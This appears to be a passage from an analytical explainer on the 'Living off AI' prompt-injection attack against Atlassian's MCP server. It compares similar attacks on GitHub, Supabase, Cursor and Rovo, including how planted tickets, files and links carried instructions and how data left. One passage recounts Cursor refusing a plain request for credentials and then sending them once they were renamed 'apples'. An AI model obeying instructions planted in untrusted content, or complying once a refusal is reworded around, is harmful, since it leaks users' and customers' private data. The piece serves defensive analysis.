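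The rule also needs more upkeep than it did in June 2025. Several of the server's current write tools, such as transitionJiraIssue and enableConfluencePublicLink, have none of Cato's three example verbs in their names. Deferred tools are even harder to catch by name, because the client calls executeWrite and specifies the real operation inside the request. An administrator could write a longer list of verbs and have the product inspect the contents of each call, but would have to revise the list whenever Atlassian added tools. Revoking write permission groups on Atlassian's side has a similar effect with less work, because Atlassian decides which group a new tool belongs to.

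A network product is also limited to inspecting traffic that crosses the company's network. If the AI application runs in its maker's cloud and calls Atlassian's server from there, the call may never pass through the company's own connection. Kale (2026), an engineer who builds systems that connect AI agents to companies' tools, criticizes the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. Kale argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to companies' endpoints and developers, and leaves openings that network-layer tools can't detect. This is one engineer's reading and isn't about support tickets, but it counts against relying on network tools alone.

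### What the logs record

Every tool call through Atlassian's server now leaves an entry in the organisation's audit log, whatever the customer's plan. According to Atlassian, each entry includes the tool's name, the action and the user who performed it. In the example, the log would show that the engineer's account opened a ticket, ran a search and added a comment.

An engineer who asked Claude whether other customers had reported the same bug, and then had it reply, would leave the same log entries as the attack. During an attack, the log also lists the engineer as the user, even though the instructions came from the outsider. An administrator may therefore notice little unless the number of tickets is unusual. Investigators who already suspect a leak can match the time of the entries with the comment on the ticket, if nobody has deleted it, and work out which customers to warn.

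An attack is harder to trace when the connection uses an API token, because the log shows the account that belongs to the token and may not have separate entries for the people who used the outside tool. If ten engineers share a support assistant that connects with one token, the log may not show whose request set off the attack. Atlassian recommends giving such an account as few permissions as possible, reviewing its activity regularly and replacing the token if anyone may have misused it. Administrators can also disable tokens. Each connection then goes through a user's own sign-in and falls under the data security policy, but any bot that relies on a token stops working.

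## Was it new, was it a vulnerability, and who is responsible?

Waizel and colleagues called the attack "a new AI security risk". Willison linked to their post the same day and began, "Stop me if you've heard this one before".

### How new the attack was

The name "Living off AI" comes at least partly from "living off the land", security researchers' term for breaking into a network and then using the programs already installed there, because an administrator's own tools attract less suspicion than malware. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, applied the phrase to AI assistants in a talk called "Living off Microsoft Copilot". Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reports that he gave it at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 8 August 2024. The talk came with a tool named LOLCopilot, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft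 Copilot*. The tool uses the Copilot of an employee whose account the attacker already controls to find that person's closest collaborators and write phishing emails to them in the employee's style.

LOLCopilot starts inside the victim's account, as the phrase "living off the land" implies. The outsider in Cato's attack never gets inside, so the name fits that attack less well. Waizel and colleagues don't mention "living off the land" or Bargury.

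But Bargury's talk also covered attacks by outsiders. Willison (2024), in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, described a video from the talk in which a user asks Copilot to summarise an email and hidden text in the email triggers data theft. Most of Cato's demonstration, ten months later, followed the same steps, with a ticket in place of the email and Claude in place of Copilot.

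An attack on GitHub's MCP server was even closer to Cato's. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described it on 26 May, 24 days before Cato's post. On GitHub, which hosts software projects, anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. The researchers filed one complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking the reader to go through all the author's projects and write up what they found. When the author asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, Claude also read the author's private projects and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The pull request included the author's salary and a plan to move to South America.

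Cato's demonstration had the same structure and used the same protocol, with a different Claude model. Invariant Labs had already called this structure a "toxic agent flow", and Willison had called it the "lethal trifecta" in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, some weeks before his essay explaining the term in full. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) later listed the three conditions for a toxic flow, which are the same as Willison's three under different labels.

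Cato added the public help desk, which is a useful contribution. The GitHub attack needs a developer who has both private and public projects and gives an assistant access to both. A support engineer who uses an assistant on tickets is exposed just by doing the job, because the job is to answer strangers. The theft is also harder to notice, since a reply on a ticket normally goes to one customer, while anyone can see a strange pull request on a public project. The targets are easy to find, too. Waizel and colleagues located many companies' Jira portals with a single Google search, though the search can't show which of those companies use an AI assistant.

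A known technique in a new product is worth an advisory, and a help-desk manager who had never heard of the GitHub attack would have learned something from Cato's. There is little to argue about in Waizel and colleagues' claim of a new target, but they also claimed "a new class of risk", and that class goes back at least to the assistants and emails that Greshake and colleagues wrote about in 2023.

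### Bug or design

Willison thought it was hard to know what Atlassian could fix, because any MCP server that combines the three parts of the trifecta "is insecure by design". The example with 400 tickets supports this view, because every permission check worked correctly and a programmer would find no faulty line of code.

Asana's bug, which made the news in the same week, was a coding fault. Asana's software was supposed to keep each organisation's data separate, and it failed to. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana released its MCP server on 1 May and discovered on 4 June that users might have been able to see data from other organisations. It took the server offline, corrected the code and wrote to the affected customers on 16 June. Nobody had attacked the server or needed to fool a model, and the repair removed nothing that customers wanted. Atlassian has no equivalent repair, because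 customers want its server to read tickets and post replies.

Software around Atlassian's products has had ordinary faults as well. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes one in mcp-atlassian, a popular unofficial server that developers run on their own machines. The server accepted connections without authentication, so anyone on the same network could write files to the developer's laptop. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Reddit post, reports that Rovo failed to isolate customers from one another. If that report is right, the fault resembles Asana's, but Atlassian doesn't appear to have confirmed it.

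Part of the dispute comes from the word "vulnerability". Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server but explained that it was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself". Both statements make sense if a vulnerability is any way of doing harm and a flaw is a mistake that someone can correct. Waizel and colleagues similarly wrote that the risk was "not about a specific vendor", although their title names Atlassian, and called it a "design flaw" that needed urgent attention.

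Cato and Willison therefore agree more than their tone suggests, but they differ over the remedy. Waizel and colleagues say the danger exists wherever AI handles untrusted input "without prompt isolation or context control", which implies that a company could add these and be safe. They don't define either term. If prompt isolation means getting the model itself to keep instructions and data apart, nobody knows how to do it reliably.

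The operator of a server can change its design, so "insecure by design" can also mislead if it suggests that the operator has nothing left to do. In August 2025, eleven weeks after Invariant Labs published, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public projects for passwords and keys, and gave prompt injection as a reason. The scan would have missed the author's salary, and a similar scan at Atlassian would miss an ordinary customer complaint. Still, it closes part of a route that Invariant Labs had said GitHub could not close alone. Atlassian could likewise offer a comment tool that writes only internal notes. The confirmation step Willison proposed would also change the design.

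The attack is best described as a design weakness, then, and some of the design belongs to Atlassian.

### The same pattern in other products

Cato sells a product that inspects traffic to many vendors' services, so it benefits commercially from a risk that spans many vendors. Its claim is therefore worth checking against attacks that other people found.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports a later attack on Cursor through Jira. Snyk Labs credit the attack to Marina Simakov and date it to 1 August 2025. A month earlier, the security company General Analysis had attacked a setup built on Supabase, a database service, as Willison recounts in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025). Supabase replied in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). Two other later reports, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* and Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026),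 concern the Rovo assistant, not the MCP server.

| Attack | Way in | What the assistant did | Way out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs, on Cursor with Jira | An email to a support address, which becomes a Jira ticket | Searched the developer's files for credentials | A web request, or a comment on the ticket | Cursor's team called it "a known issue" and advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content |
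| General Analysis, on Supabase with Cursor | A support ticket stored in the database | Read a private table of access tokens | A new message in the same ticket | Supabase conceded that its guardrails were not enough and advised against connecting agents to live data |
| PromptArmor, on Rovo | An uploaded file with hidden instructions | Searched Jira and Confluence | A web address containing the data, which Rovo opened | Atlassian acknowledged the report and, by PromptArmor's account, sent nothing further |
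| Varonis, on Rovo | A link that puts a prompt into Rovo's chat | Searched the data that the user could access | A web request to the attacker's server | Atlassian fixed it |

The Supabase attack is nearly the same as Cato's. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, and one of them contains instructions for the assistant to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket. The permissions were worse than in Cato's case because Cursor was using a service account that bypasses the database's row-level security, the rules about which user may see which rows. Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to obey any instructions in the results, and had tested the warnings on weaker models. The warnings reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

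Zenity's account is valuable because it includes failed attempts. The first ticket asked for API keys, the passwords that programs use, and Cursor refused, citing good security practice. The next asked for "apples", which it defined as long strings beginning with the same letters as a common kind of access token. Cursor found one and sent it. In another test, the researchers planted dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the machine and called them "waffles". Cursor refused several versions of that request before one worked, and then prepared to send the credentials to an outside website. It stopped only because the researchers had switched off auto-run, the setting that lets Cursor act without asking. A model that refuses a plainly worded request for credentials may still comply when the request is reworded, so success rates from a fixed set of attacks may not show how it would respond to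 other wordings.

The attacks on Rovo resemble Cato's less closely. PromptArmor put its instructions in an uploaded document and said support tickets could also carry them, but didn't demonstrate that route. Rovo then added Jira and Confluence data to the end of a web address and opened it, so the data appeared in the attacker's server logs. This worked even after an administrator had disabled web search, because that setting didn't disable Rovo's tool for opening web pages. Varonis used a web link that put a whole prompt into Rovo's chat and ran it after one click by a signed-in employee. This entry point has little in common with Cato's, because the instructions arrived where the user's own request would normally go.

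Atlassian's different responses suggest that a flaw is easier to treat as a bug when the fix removes something few people need. According to The Hacker News (2026), Atlassian fixed the Varonis flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the reporter received a $6,000 bounty. Atlassian could treat that flaw as a bug because hardly anyone needs a stranger's link to start a search of their company's files. It could probably do the same with the route PromptArmor found for getting data out, by stopping Rovo from opening addresses that Rovo has composed. Neither option exists for a help desk, which has to read customers' tickets and reply to them, even though an attack can arrive in a ticket and data can leave in the reply. Of all these attacks, Cato's and the Supabase one are therefore the hardest to fix by removing a feature nobody will miss.

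PromptArmor reported its finding to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, got a case number two days later, wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, and published on 5 August. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix, and it was unclear whether the July repair had affected this route. Atlassian does not seem to have announced a fix since.

The pattern holds, but Cato linked it a little too closely to MCP. Waizel and colleagues tied the risk to unchecked external input "with MCP", but the published accounts of both Rovo attacks don't mention the protocol, and Supabase also says the problem isn't specific to it. The cases share the trifecta, and the data can leave by an indirect route. Varonis cites SearchLeak, an attack on an assistant that could not reach the internet, in which the data escaped through trusted services and the user's browser.

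Invariant Labs, Zenity, PromptArmor and Varonis all sell security products, so the commercial objection to Cato applies to them too. Some of their labels are similarly inflated. Zenity advertises a "0click" attack that begins when a developer asks for help with a ticket, and PromptArmor a "zero-click" one that begins when someone uploads a file. Supabase had an incentive to say that its product was safe with AI agents, but it warned that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. That warning supports Cato's central claim, that a malicious ticket can make an assistant leak data, better than another vendor's demonstration would. The claim holds regardless of Cato's commercial interest, but no published test supports Cato's other claim, that its rule detects suspicious prompts "in real time".

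Researchers have shown repeatedly that this kind of theft is possible, but none of these reports describes one by criminals. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and The Hacker News noted that neither Rovo report contained evidence of real attacks. Some thefts may still have gone unnoticed, because they can look like routine work in the logs.

### Who should have prevented it

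Atlassian's customer note puts much of the burden on the company that connects the assistant. There is a fair case for this, because the company knows who can file tickets, what the tickets contain and which assistants its staff use, and no one else knows all three. Cursor's team took a similar view, telling Zenity that users should review each server before installing it. Supabase more bluntly advised never connecting an AI agent to production data, the live data of a working business.

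A software developer can follow that advice by using a test database of invented customers, but a help desk has to work with live tickets written by strangers. For a help desk, connecting "only trusted content" would mean not connecting its tickets at all, yet Atlassian's newer JSM tools handle exactly this kind of content. It is fair to expect customers to restrict what the assistant can reach, but less fair to expect a support manager to work out that searching tickets and answering them, each harmless alone, are dangerous together.

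The model's developer can make the attack fail more often. In the GitHub case, Invariant Labs reported that fairly simple instructions fooled Claude 4 Opus, then a new model with extensive safety training. Newer models do better. But iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency recommends controls in the harness, the software around the model. It makes little sense to hold a developer responsible for guaranteeing that the attack will fail, since no one knows how to do that. Anthropic's responsibility extends beyond the model, though, because it also introduced MCP and makes the Claude applications.

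Those client applications can do things that the model and the server can't, because they have a record that a stranger's ticket entered the conversation before the assistant searched for others. Invariant Labs proposed using this kind of record on GitHub to limit an assistant to one project per session, with the software blocking any call to another. The equivalent for a help desk, one ticket per session, would have stopped Cato's demonstration whatever calls the model attempted. It would also stop an engineer from using the assistant to check whether other customers have the same bug, which is one of the better reasons to have an assistant.

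A more flexible approach is to split the work between two models. In an online discussion of the Supabase attack, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), one commenter argued that one context should read the tickets and another should run the database queries, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. Supabase recommends a published design along these lines, CaMeL, to companies that run the whole system themselves. For HELP-214, a model without any tools would read the ticket and fill in a short form with fields such as the product and the type of fault. Ordinary code would check the form, and a second model would plan the tool calls without seeing the customer's words. The form has to be strict, because a free-text summary could carry instructions from the ticket to the second model. As the commenter pointed out, Cursor had only one context, so only the maker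 of the client could set this up, not its users.

Atlassian knows who will read a comment. A general-purpose client may connect to hundreds of services, and its maker can't be expected to know that comments in one Jira project stay among colleagues while those in another are emailed to a customer, so only Atlassian's tool can mark the difference. This is the strongest reason to assign Atlassian a large share of the responsibility for the attack, even though the model that followed the ticket's instructions was someone else's. The makers of clients bear a comparable share for letting a model read a stranger's text while it has an employee's permissions, with no safeguard between the two.

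Fewer parties share the blame with Rovo. Atlassian gets some of Rovo's models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it builds the assistant, runs the service that holds the data and decides which tools the assistant may use. It can't call Rovo's client a third party's product, so its reported silence towards PromptArmor is harder to defend than its silence about Cato.
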